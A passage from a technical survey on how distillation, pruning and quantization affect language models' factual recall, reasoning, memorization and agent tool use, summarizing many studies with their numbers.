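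Even the size of the gap depends on which original model the student is compared with. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that the Minitron student with half its layers removed kept 49% of the original's GSM8K score, while von Rad and colleagues found 39%. The student answered 24% of the problems correctly in the first study and 30% in the second, but the original must have scored about 49% in the first, against 77% in the second. One study probably used Meta's base model as the original and the other its chat version.

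Comparing a distilled model with models other than its teacher can be more informative. It can be compared with a model of the same size trained on the same text without a teacher, to measure what distillation adds, or with students of other sizes made by the same recipe, to measure the effect of size.

### Matching probabilities and copying text

Training a student to match its teacher's next-token probabilities is called logit distillation, after the logits, or raw scores, behind those probabilities. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, write the standard loss as

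L = (1 − α) × L_CE + α × L_KL

L_CE is the ordinary training loss, −log p_S(x), where p_S(x) is the probability that the student gave to the token x that really came next. L_KL measures how far the student is from the teacher:

L_KL = τ² × Σ p_T(v) × log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and τ is the temperature. The weight α ranges from 0, where the student learns only from the text, to 1, where it learns only from the teacher.

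This version is the forward KL divergence. Swapping the teacher and the student in the formula gives the reverse KL divergence, which penalizes different mistakes. Suppose the teacher gives two words 50% each, and the student gives one of them 99% and the other 1%. The forward loss is 1.61 and the reverse loss is 0.64, because the reverse loss mostly depends on how much probability the teacher gives to the words the student would write. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026) notes a common view that forward KL makes a small student spread its probability too thinly, over continuations that make no sense, while reverse KL lets it concentrate on the teacher's main choices.

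The other common method, which DeepSeek used for its small reasoning models, trains the student with the ordinary loss on text generated by the teacher. It doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so it works with any teacher that can be queried over the internet. The training text contains only the token selected at each step, with no information about the alternatives.

### Recall and maths in the Ministral 3 family

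Mistral used logit distillation for its Ministral 3 models. It pruned a 24-billion-parameter model to 14 billion parameters and trained the result to match the original's probabilities. It then pruned and trained that model in the same way to reach 8 billion parameters, and again to reach 3 billion. The technical report, *Ministral 3* (2026), gives these scores for the base models, before any chat training. The last column is the share of the original's score that the smallest student kept.

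| Test | Original, 24B | 14B | 8B | 3B | Retention, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (closed-book) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 | 75% |
| NaturalQuestions (closed-book) | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 | 64% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 87% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 71.6 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 63.0 | 88% |
| MATH (written answers) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 | 108% |
| MathVista (maths with pictures) | 51.3 | 43.6 | 35.7 | 23.3 | 45% |

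The original model answers 79.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly and the 3-billion-parameter student 59.2%, so the error rate nearly doubles, from 20.7% to 40.8%. On MATH, the student scores higher than the original, 60.1% to 55.8%. Test format partly explained the contrast in UniComp, but it can't here because both tests require the model to produce its own answer.

A student may beat its teacher at maths because its training text contained more maths. Mistral also found that students did better when the teacher had been through chat and reasoning training, so the version that taught them may have been stronger at maths than the one in the table. Comparing the students with each other avoids most of this problem because they were trained the same way. The 3-billion-parameter student kept 89% of the 14-billion-parameter student's MATH score, 79% of its TriviaQA score and 73% of its NaturalQuestions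 score. Recall still fell more than maths, but the difference is much smaller than in the comparison with the teacher.

The loss of recall looks like an ordinary effect of size. TriviaQA fell by 20 points for an eightfold reduction in parameters, or about 22 points per tenfold reduction, which is between the slopes Li found for common and for moderately obscure facts. Maths depends much more on the recipe. Mistral ran the same tests on two rival families of base models:

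| Model | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.0 | 29.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 59.2 | 60.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 53.0 | 40.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.8 | 48.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 74.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 70.3 | 62.0 |

Among the three smallest models, the best maths score is twice the worst, while the recall scores are within 11 points of each other. The training recipe also affects recall, since Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma recalls about as many facts as Mistral's 24-billion-parameter original. Developers can apparently trade one ability for the other to some extent, and a small model that is good at maths may have been short of facts from the start.

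The largest loss in the Ministral table is on MathVista, which tests maths with images, rather than on facts or written maths. The smallest student kept less than half of the teacher's score, although Mistral copied the part of the network that processes images unchanged into every student.

### Distillation before and during mid-training

He and colleagues' study, from September 2026, isolates the effect of the teacher. They trained students with 1 billion parameters on the same text with and without a teacher, so size and data were equal. The teachers were chat-trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the pre-training experiment, the students started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. In the mid-training experiment, they started from a checkpoint that had already seen 4 trillion tokens and trained on 60 billion more. (Mid-training is a stage of continued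 next-token prediction on a smaller, better text collection, before chat training begins.)

During pre-training, moderate forward KL distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. Stronger distillation began to lower recall, especially with reverse KL. During mid-training, reasoning still improved, but no teacher and no value of α gave better recall than ordinary training. The table shows the mid-training results with the 7-billion-parameter teacher, using α = 0.5 for the two KL methods.

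| Training method | GSM8K | MATH | TriviaQA | NaturalQuestions | SimpleQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 40.4 | 3.8 | 56.7 | 25.5 | 8.7 | 43.6 |
| Forward KL | 57.8 | 7.6 | 53.9 | 24.7 | 8.4 | 49.5 |
| Reverse KL | 62.1 | 10.4 | 53.1 | 24.1 | 8.4 | 50.1 |
| Switch Distillation | 69.7 | 14.8 | 54.9 | 24.6 | 8.4 | 51.6 |

With forward KL, the average over six reasoning tests rose from 26.1 to 36.1, while the average over the three recall tests fell only from 30.3 to 29.0. The drop in recall reflects a slower gain in facts than with ordinary training, rather than a collapse. MMLU went up while closed-book recall went down, so a developer who checked knowledge only with MMLU would have concluded that distillation added facts.

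He and colleagues explain the pattern through the teacher's entropy, which is low when the teacher is confident about the next token and high when it spreads probability over many tokens. Teachers had low entropy on maths and instructions and higher entropy on general web text. Students also learned the low-entropy facts first. After 4 trillion tokens, a student had learned 67% of the fifth of facts on which the teacher was most confident, but only 5% of the fifth on which it was least confident. The teacher therefore gives weak guidance on most of the facts still to be learned in mid-training.

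The loss function shows why a student learns more slowly when its teacher gives the correct token a low probability. Ordinary training raises the score of the correct token with a force of 1 − p_S, and matching the teacher raises it with a force of p_T − p_S (at a temperature of 1), where p_S and p_T are the probabilities that the student and teacher give that token. With α = 0.5, the two average to 0.5 × (1 + p_T) − p_S. If the student gives the correct token a probability of 1% and the teacher gives it 90%, the force is 0.94, nearly the same as the 0.99 of ordinary training. If the teacher gives it only 5%, the force is 0.52. He et al. measured this effect in their students and found that, for the facts with the highest entropy, the force was about half as strong as in ordinary training.

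Switch Distillation ranks the tokens in each batch by the teacher's entropy. The student matches the teacher (with reverse KL) on the 20% with the lowest entropy and learns the rest from the text alone. This gave the best reasoning scores and recovered about a third of the TriviaQA points lost with forward KL. Picking the 20% at random instead lowered the reasoning average by 6.5 points. After chat training, the Switch student scored 79.8 on GSM8K, against 67.0 for the student trained without a teacher. The two were level on TriviaQA, at 53.6 and 53.3, partly because the student trained without a teacher lost 3.4 points on it during chat training.

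The experiments used very small students, and the main results come from one model family, though the same trends appeared in SmolLM2. Within those limits, this is the best evidence that distillation itself, apart from the student's size, can favour reasoning over recall. It also shows that the effect depends on when in training the teacher is used.

### Memorized text in students

Besides facts, models can memorize passages word for word. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million passages of web text. They then trained two copies of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the same passages, one with the large model as teacher and one without. They counted a passage as memorized if the model, given the first 50 tokens, wrote the next 50 exactly.

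The teacher had memorized 0.33% of the passages, the small model trained without a teacher 0.17%, and the student 0.07%. Of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized and the small model without a teacher had not, the student could recite 18. The other two models had also memorized almost everything that the student had. Students of OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 teachers likewise memorized far less than models of the same size trained without a teacher, yet they predicted new text nearly as well as their teachers.

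Students trained on text their teacher had written inherited 2.7 times as many of its memorized passages as students trained to match its probabilities, though both memorized a similar amount in total. An earlier study of machine translation, which Borkar and colleagues cite, found that students trained on their teachers' text usually inherit what the teachers memorized. So not every form of distillation keeps students from inheriting memorized passages. Reciting a passage is also a stricter test than knowing a fact, because a model can learn a fact from many differently worded passages.

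### Students that learn from wrong answers

If reasoning passes to students more easily than facts do, mistakes in the teacher's reasoning might do little harm. Yu, Liang and colleagues tested this in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (October 2026). They had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems and sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right (22,222) or wrong (25,778). They then trained one copy of each student on the right solutions and another on the wrong ones.

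Over all the students, training on wrong solutions gave 94.7% of the improvement that training on right solutions gave. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 19.1% on five maths tests before training, 42.8% after training on right solutions and 43.2% after training on wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B gained less from wrong solutions, rising from 17.5% to 26.7%, compared with 29.2% after training on right ones.

Two further experiments suggest the students weren't copying answers. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of the training problems before training and 34.6% after training on wrong solutions to those same problems. A 14-billion-parameter student trained only on 643 problems it could already solve improved about as much as one trained on 3,000 random problems. Yu and colleagues conclude that the students mainly learned how to reason step by step, using knowledge they already had.

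That conclusion is well supported, but the stronger inference that procedure transfers and facts don't would need a different experiment, for several reasons:

- **The wrong solutions were mostly right.** In one example, the model had to multiply 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004. It saw that nearly everything cancels, but it started counting at 2 instead of 1 and got 503/2 instead of 502. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the wrong solutions were nearly correct, so their result covers small slips and not broken reasoning.
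- **The teacher had few facts to give.** It had 4 billion parameters, no more than most of its students. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma teacher gave the same pattern, but again with maths problems, which need few rare facts.
- **Nobody tested recall.** The broader tests were multiple-choice questions and programming.

A direct test would distill from a much larger teacher whose solutions contain facts the student lacks, including some altered facts, and then check whether the student can recall them without supporting text. Until someone runs this test, the evidence that facts transfer poorly comes mainly from the mid-training results and the memorized passages.

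Other work supports the idea that distillation draws on what the student could already do. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) took answers written by distilled models and measured how probable each sentence was for the distilled model, its teacher and the student before distillation. If a sentence has a probability of 0.6 for the teacher and 0.2 for the original student, it probably came from the teacher. If both give it 0.5 and the distilled model gives it 0.8, distillation has strengthened something that was already there. These two kinds of sentence made up more than 70% of the text on average. Sentences from the teacher came mostly at the beginning, where the model analyses the question and plans. In DeepSeek's 7- and 8-billion-parameter students, strengthened sentences were more common in wrong answers than in right ones, so distillation also seems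 to strengthen bad habits.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, compared six DeepSeek students with the chat models closest to their starting points. In formal reasoning, average accuracy rose from 83.9% to 96.4% on syllogisms and from 78.7% to 87.2% on problems about relations such as "taller than". On commonsense judgements about cause and effect, it rose only from 64.8% to 67.1%, though the teacher scored 88.9%.

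The students were worse than their teacher, however, at judging when to think hard. Hu and colleagues correlated the length of each model's reasoning with the time that people needed for the same problem. The correlation was 0.64 for the teacher, 0.53 for the chat models and 0.34 for the students. The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the chat models. These are averages over only six pairs, and the researchers counted the whole reply for the chat models but only the reasoning for the students. Still, the students seem to have learned the teacher's style of long reasoning better than its ability to judge when a problem needs it.

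### Better answers with worse steps

The strongest evidence against the view that reasoning transfers well comes from medicine. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a much larger DeepSeek model's solutions to questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. On 1,273 new questions, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4% when they scored the most common of 64 answers to each question, and from 72.9% to 76.3% when they scored the model's single most probable answer.

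Another language model also judged the reasoning one step at a time. It saw the question, the correct answer and a single step, and marked the step as correct, wrong or uncertain. Excluding uncertain steps, 30.6% of the student's steps were wrong before distillation and 50.3% afterwards, compared with 17.3% of the teacher's. The increase remained when the judge didn't see the correct answer. It also remained on questions that the student answered correctly both before and after distillation, where wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

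Accuracy can rise alongside the errors because choosing one of a few options needs little information. If a wrong option gets 34 of the 64 votes and the right one gets 30, moving five votes from the wrong option to the right one changes the outcome, even if the explanations are no better. This is consistent with the data, in which the right option's average share of the votes rose only from 71.4% to 76.2%. In 123 of the 159 questions answered correctly only after distillation, the right option had already been the runner-up.

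The absolute rates varied between judges, so the 50.3% figure is less reliable than the direction of change. The rate rose with every judge, by between 7.7 and 19.8 points. A clinician who checked 150 steps without knowing their source marked as wrong 27.4% of the steps from the student before distillation, 40.7% of those from the student afterwards and 2.4% of the teacher's. If the steps were split about evenly among the three models, the student's increase is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the clinician's check supports the judges' result but couldn't establish it alone.

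Wrong steps rose less in larger students, from 22.8% to 30.6% in Qwen3-32B. They didn't rise on school science questions, and on GSM8K they rose only from 6.7% to 11.3%. Mistral-7B, which initially got only 48.6% of the medical answers right, improved in both answers and steps. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when the student is good enough to imitate an expert's style and a short answer is weak evidence that the explanation is true.

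This audit conflicts less with the other evidence than it seems to. The judges marked factual errors, such as a disease wrongly ruled out or an association overstated, and the clinician found that most of the marked steps contained medical falsehoods. The student learned to write like a specialist, making many precise claims, without gaining the specialist's knowledge. This is what we would expect if distillation transfers the procedure but not the facts behind it. The errors still make the reasoning less useful to anyone who reads it to check the model's work.

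### Overconfidence and misleading teachers

The medical student model's share of wrong steps rose by 20 points, but its rate of hedging words barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.42. Zhan and colleagues suggest that such overconfidence arises because reinforcement learning rewards teachers for guessing, and students then copy the confident guesses without the knowledge that makes the teachers' guesses likely to be right.

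Zhan and colleagues' evidence on overconfident students is indirect, because the students learned from sabotaged teachers. They fine-tuned each teacher to keep its own scores while becoming hard to learn from, partly to help companies protect their models from copying. Gemma-3-12B still solved 65% of a set of maths problems, but a 4-billion-parameter student that learned from it fell from 41% to 17%. On knowledge questions, such students often wrote fluent falsehoods. On reasoning problems, some reached the right answer, kept checking and switched to a wrong one, much like the overthinking quantized models. When the teacher continued from the same point in the text, it kept the right answer 89 to 95% of the time, so the students had already reached the solution but failed to stop there. In the medical audit, where nobody had tampered with the teacher, the student's confidence in its final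 answers became better matched to its accuracy, so overconfidence doesn't affect every part of a student's output.

Ordinary teachers can also steer students toward wrong answers. Zhan and colleagues collected right and wrong solutions to each problem from student models and checked which kind had the lower distillation loss. On maths, a wrong solution had the lower loss on 22 to 39% of problems. On graduate-level knowledge questions, this happened 38 to 66% of the time, and the rate was highest with the largest teacher, Qwen3-32B. This agrees with the finding that teachers guide students better on procedures than on facts.

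Yet distillation doesn't always favour reasoning. In the same experiments, distilling from an unmodified teacher with forward KL lowered Qwen3-1.7B's maths score from 52.6% to 46.5% but raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, from 29.7% to 45.8%. Gemma-3-4B improved on both. When Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen teacher to be easier to learn from, the student reached 61.5% on maths and 54.6% on MMLU-Pro. Changing the student, the test or how the teacher is prepared can reverse the order in which a distilled model appears to lose its abilities.

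## Tests of compressed models as agents

In the tests covered so far, a model reads a question or a document and writes one answer. An agent repeatedly calls a tool, such as a search function or a program that runs code, reads the result and decides what to do next, until the task ends. An early mistake can lead to more mistakes because it becomes part of the text that the model reads at every later step. But the model also reads error messages and test results, so it can notice and fix mistakes.

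*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a way to measure how errors spread. It counts a tool call as correct if the model picks the right tool and fills in the right arguments. It scores calls both after a history with no mistakes and after the model's own history, mistakes included. A decline in the first score comes from the growing length of the text, and the gap between the two scores comes from earlier mistakes. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents with unreliable tools and found that accuracy generally fell as tasks required more tools, from 57.7% to 46.2% for one model. That study did not involve compression, but it suggests why a compressed agent might do worse than its scores on single answers imply.

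### ACBench

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced ACBench, the first benchmark of agent abilities after quantization and pruning, in *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* It combines existing tests of tool use, workflow planning, long documents and what they call real-world applications, including text adventure games and simulated science experiments. They tested 15 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Quantization to 4 bits lowered scores by 1 to 3% on tool use and workflow planning, but by 10 to 15% on the applications.

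The difference fits the idea that errors build up. In the planning tests the model mostly writes out a plan, and the tool tests largely score steps separately, so one bad step can't ruin the next. In the application tests, each action changes the environment the model is working in. But the difference may have other explanations, since the five application tests contain only 20 to 90 tasks each and may be harder.

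Compression hurt smaller models more, as in the reasoning tests. Qwen2.5-3B lost up to half its score on some planning tasks, while the 32-billion-parameter version kept its score. Compression also hurt performance more when models had to write tool calls in JSON than in plain text, which is consistent with Wang and Bagci's results on answer formats. Quantization generally preserved tool use better than pruning.

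The distilled reasoning models did worst, which shows that a student can improve at reasoning while becoming much worse as an agent. DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.6% on the tool tests, compared with 70% for the ordinary chat version, and 20% on workflow planning, compared with 44%. On a set of planning games, its progress rate was 1%, compared with 33%. The two models have the same number of weights, so size can't fully explain the gap. Dong and colleagues suggest that the teacher had little training in tool use, and that a small student trained hard on maths loses other skills.

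### Tool-call errors that the final score hides

A benchmark that reports only whether the agent finished the task can miss a large increase in errors along the way. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, found such an increase in τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests from a user played by another language model. They ran 114 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks four times each, for 456 episodes per condition in each domain.

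The tests covered Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, each in an ordinary version and a mixture-of-experts version. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The telecom tests also included two Qwen 3.5 models. The simulated user always ran in 16 bits, so only the agent's precision changed. At 4 bits, the final score did not change significantly in any of the ten combinations of model and domain. The table shows the telecom results and the share of the agent's tool calls that named a tool it didn't have.

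| Model | Final score, 16 bits | Final score, 4 bits | Calls to missing tools, 16 bits | Calls to missing tools, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 65.4% | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B (mixture of experts) | 54.2% | 50.7% | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B (mixture of experts) | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
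| Qwen-3.5-9B | 91.6% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Nearly all of the missing tools exist, but only the customer can run them. In the telecom tasks, the agent has to ask the customer to run a speed test or check the SIM card on their own phone. Gemma-4-31B often tried to run these tools itself and got an error. In one episode, the 4-bit version worked out that the phone was on a slow network and got the customer to change the setting. But it also called one of the customer's tools four times and another six times, and the tenth failure ended the episode with a score of zero. The 16-bit version solved the same task without these errors.

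Quantization made Gemma-4-31B's existing tool-calling mistake more frequent and added almost no new ones. The model made 649 of these wrong calls in 16 bits and 1,646 in 4 bits, and only three of the 1,646 named a tool that the 16-bit version had never wrongly called. This is consistent with the margin argument, in which rounding mostly changes decisions that were already close. The rate of wrong calls was 17.0% at 8 bits, so the increase happened between 8 and 4 bits. Quantization has little to amplify in a model that rarely makes the mistake, such as Qwen-3.6, but a high starting rate doesn't guarantee a large increase. The Gemma mixture-of-experts model began at nearly the same rate as Gemma-4-31B and rose by only 4 percentage points, which was not significant.

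The final score stayed flat because τ²-bench ends an episode only after ten failed calls. Gemma-4-31B's failed calls per episode rose from 1.45 to 3.64, and the number of episodes that reached this limit rose from 5 to 46. The agent could usually still finish within the limit, and many of the 46 episodes would have failed anyway.

Jang and colleagues then used the logs to work out what the scores would have been with a smaller error budget. The gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Gemma-4-31B was 1.3 points with ten errors allowed, 7.5 with five and 16.7 with two. In the other nine combinations of model and domain, the gap never widened by more than 0.2 points. The smaller-budget scores are projections from finished episodes, and Jang and colleagues say a new run with the smaller budget would be the decisive test. The main weakness is that the whole effect comes from one model in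 one domain.

The researchers also tried a repair loop, which checks each tool call, rejects invalid ones and asks the model to correct them, up to three times each. Calls to missing tools fell from 1,646 to 82, but much of that drop occurred because the loop stops bad calls before they reach the environment that counts them. The score, a more informative measure, rose from 65.4% to 71.3% for the 4-bit version and from 66.7% to 68.9% for the 16-bit one. The 4-bit gain was the only significant change in 15 combinations of model and precision. Chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about a fifth of the time, but this one appeared where the researchers' explanation predicts it.

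### Coding agents

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether coding agents can repair the damage from compression, since they have a good chance to do so by running their programs and seeing what went wrong. The study used 115 problems from programming competitions and tested Qwen2.5-Coder models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with the 24-billion-parameter Devstral. The agent could run its code up to five times per problem. Each model attempted every problem three times, in 16 bits and in 4 bits with AWQ and GPTQ.

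No model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, but the baselines were so low that the test could detect only large losses. The 16-bit models solved 5 to 14% of the problems, and every model scored zero on a harder set, which the researchers left out. Qwen-32B solved 48 of its 345 attempts in 16 bits, 37 with AWQ and 38 with GPTQ. With either method it kept a little under 80% of its 16-bit score, and the loss just missed significance when the researchers treated each problem as one unit. These results don't prove that 4-bit coding agents are as good as the originals.

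The way the models solved problems changed more than the number they solved. In 16 bits, Qwen-7B solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running it at least once. With AWQ, the numbers were 0 and 25. The second count includes problems where the model's first program was already right, so the quantized model may just have tested its work more often, rather than repaired more failed programs. Devstral changed in the opposite direction, trying to use the code-running tool on 42% of problems in 16 bits and 21% with GPTQ. Most of its calls were malformed even before quantization, so its results provide little evidence about repair.

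*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) gives clearer evidence of repair. Quantizing a mixture-of-experts model to 2 bits lowered its score on programming problems, but the model recovered the whole loss when it could see the test results and fix its program once. Jha concludes that tests with one attempt overstate the harm from compression. In Jang and colleagues' results, however, repair attempts concealed a doubling of the error rate. The two findings are compatible because repair is a real gain if the agent will have the same chances to fix its mistakes in use, but it makes test scores misleading if the first mistake sends an email or deletes a file.

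Jha also removed half the experts from two models, choosing which ones to keep based on coding. The main coding score did not detectably fall, and nearly all the damage was to other abilities. The choice of experts matters more for agents working on larger software projects. In *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models*, Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026) pruned three models with up to 122 billion parameters and tested them on SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent must change an existing project's code. Older methods score each expert separately, while theirs also measures which experts tend to work on the same token and avoids removing several that contribute together.

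With half the experts removed, the new method beat REAP, the best-known older method, on SWE-Bench Pro by an average of 2.8 points and a maximum of 6.1. The choice of method made less difference on a test of factual recall. Tseng and colleagues suggest that long agent tasks use many different combinations of experts, so breaking up those combinations does more harm. The test compared two pruned models with each other, so it does not measure how much either lost relative to the original.

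### Tool use in Polish from 8 to 2 bits

Most agent tests of quantized models cover 4-bit precision and perhaps 8-bit. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested six levels of precision, which can show where performance begins to drop. Most of the 67 tasks require two to six calls to weather tools, with later calls depending on the results of earlier ones. The tools are described in English, and most of the instructions are in Polish.

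Bielik-Minitron-7B is a pruned and distilled version of Bielik-11B, made with the approach that Sreenivas and colleagues used on Llama. The third model, PLLuM-8B, is a Polish adaptation of Llama 3.1. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 80.6 | 83.6 | 74.6 | 53.7 | 71.6 | 4.5 |
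| Bielik-Minitron-7B | 44.8 | 46.3 | 52.2 | 50.7 | 46.3 | 14.9 |
| PLLuM-8B | 19.4 | 17.9 | 10.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 1.5 |

All three models collapsed between 3 and 2 bits. At 3 bits and above, none declined steadily. Bielik-11B did worse at 4 bits than at 3, but the difference was not significant after corrections for repeated tasks and multiple comparisons. Prejzner set out to test whether agent skills fail before general quality does but did not measure general quality, so the study can't show how early tool use fails relative to other abilities.

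The models failed in different ways at the same threshold. At 2 bits, Bielik-11B answered at the first step without calling a tool in 37 of its 64 failures, and nearly all of these answers stated an invented temperature, forecast or alert. In 18 of them, the model followed the pattern of an example sentence in its instructions about the weather in Kraków. Bielik-Minitron-7B tended to keep going, and in 27 of its 36 failures at 3 bits it used every step it was allowed, much like the reasoning models that could not stop.

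Pruning and distillation reduced task completion more than quantization to 3 bits did. At 8 bits, the smaller Bielik completed little more than half as many tasks as its parent. Part of the gap came from formatting errors. When a task needed a third tool, the smaller model often wrote the tool's name in the wrong field, and the software rejected the call. Allowing it one attempt to correct a malformed step raised its score from 44.8% to 56.7%, but did not improve the parent's. The smaller model also made errors unrelated to formatting. In six tests, a tool returned a list of cities that was not sorted by distance, and the instructions said to take the first. At 8 bits, the parent passed all six and the smaller model passed none.

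Prejzner's own checks suggest that the exact scores are less certain than the collapse. In an early version, the checker rejected some correct calculations because the model had rounded an intermediate result, which made the collapse appear to start between 4 and 3 bits. Randomness was a bigger problem, because the table comes only from runs in which the model always chose its most probable token. With some randomness added, Bielik-11B completed 8, 49 and 48 of the 67 tasks in three runs at 8 bits, and 13, 43 and 51 at 3 bits. At each precision, one of the three runs went badly wrong, largely through malformed tool calls, and scores varied far more between runs than between 8 and 3 bits.

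### Recovery when a tool fails

Agents also have to recover when a tool fails temporarily. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 20 order-processing tasks. In each test, one tool call failed once but would succeed if the agent repeated it. The study used five different wordings of the agents' instructions.

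As in other studies of this kind, each version first attempted the tasks without faults, and Hu then added faults only to the tasks that version had completed. Because the versions may have completed different tasks, it is unclear which tasks to compare. The next table shows the results for Llama with one wording of the instructions. Positive numbers favour the 8-bit version and negative numbers favour the 4-bit version. Lenient scoring accepts an unevaluated calculation such as "200.0 * 0.5" as an answer, while strict scoring requires the final number and correctly formatted output throughout.

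| Tasks counted | Lenient scoring | Strict scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Those each version completed without faults | −17.5 points | −42.9 |
| Those both versions completed without faults | 0 | −33.3 |
| All 20, counting the rest as failures | +28.3 | −15.0 |

Without faults, the 8-bit version had completed 19 of the 20 tasks and the 4-bit version 10. The 4-bit version then recovered from every fault, but only on the tasks it had already completed. The two versions did equally well on the nine tasks that both had completed, and the 8-bit version was ahead over all 20 because it could do more of them. Strict scoring put the 4-bit version ahead, because 30 of the 8-bit version's 38 successes had given a sum instead of a number, compared with 3 of the 4-bit version's 20.

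On one set of ten tasks, the 4-bit version of Qwen's recovery rate was 50 points higher than the 8-bit version's with one wording and 35 points lower with another. A 3-bit version of Llama, tested on nine tasks, never recovered with one wording and recovered 67 to 100% of the time with the other four. In nearly all of its failures, it had labelled a temporary fault permanent. The study used only 20 very similar tasks, so it can't show how often wording reverses the ranking of 4-bit and 8-bit agents, but it is a good reason to distrust any single comparison of them.

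On τ²-bench, Jang and colleagues report that Gemma-4-31B recovered after a failed call 55% of the time at both 16-bit and 4-bit precision, and conclude that quantization did not weaken recovery. But the 4-bit version had failed calls in more episodes, probably including easier ones that the 16-bit version got through without error. The two rates therefore come from different sets of episodes, and recovery on equally hard ones could have become worse.

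### Reading at low precision and writing at high precision

An agent reads far more text than it writes, sometimes tens of times more, because the instructions, tool descriptions and earlier results go back into the model at every step. Rounding errors can change only the text that the model writes.

*Mix-Quant* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores weights and activations in 4 bits while the model reads its input and in 16 bits while it writes its output. The table shows the average score on three agent tests: one of tool calling, one of memory for long conversations, and τ²-bench.

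| Model | 16 bits | 4 bits throughout | Reads in 4 bits, writes in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.9 | 38.6 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.3 | 70.4 | 74.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B (mixture of experts) | 66.1 | 56.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.6 | 76.2 | 77.1 |

The mixed arrangement recovered 57 to 67% of the loss. It speeds up reading by up to three times but doesn't save memory, because the system needs both the 4-bit and the 16-bit weights.

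Models that read in 16 bits and wrote in 4 did only slightly worse than models that read in 4 and wrote in 16, which suggests that errors in writing are not the main problem. Over five tests, including two on long documents, Gemma-4-26B lost 3.6 points when it read in 4 bits and 4.0 when it wrote in 4 bits, but 10.5 points when it did both. Qwen3-8B lost 2.1 points from reading in 4 bits and 3.7 from writing in 4 bits.

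These losses may be larger than those in Jang and colleagues' study because the activations were quantized too. On τ²-bench, Qwen3.5-9B fell from 86.7 to 76.3 with both weights and activations in 4 bits. With only the weights in 4 bits, the same model showed no loss on the telecom tasks. The two studies used different hardware and possibly different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

### Tasks that last for hours

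None of these tests involved anything close to hours of work. The median telecom conversation had about 16 agent turns, the coding agents could run their programs five times, and the Polish chains needed at most six calls. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, November 2026) gave each agent up to two hours to find an input that triggered a known bug in real software, given a description of the bug. The agents made three attempts at each of ten tasks.

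Quantization barely changed how often two Qwen 3.5 models succeeded. The 4-bit versions completed 19 and 15 of 30 attempts, compared with 18 and 14 for the 16-bit originals. But six of the tasks were easy for most models, and on the other four no Qwen 3.5 model succeeded more than twice in 12 attempts at any precision. With scores so close to the maximum on some tasks and to zero on others, the test could miss a considerable loss. Newer Qwen models did better on the hard tasks, but García-Carrasco and colleagues had no 4-bit versions of them. Long runs also did not necessarily involve long chains of useful work, since almost half of the runs with any submission succeeded on the first one.

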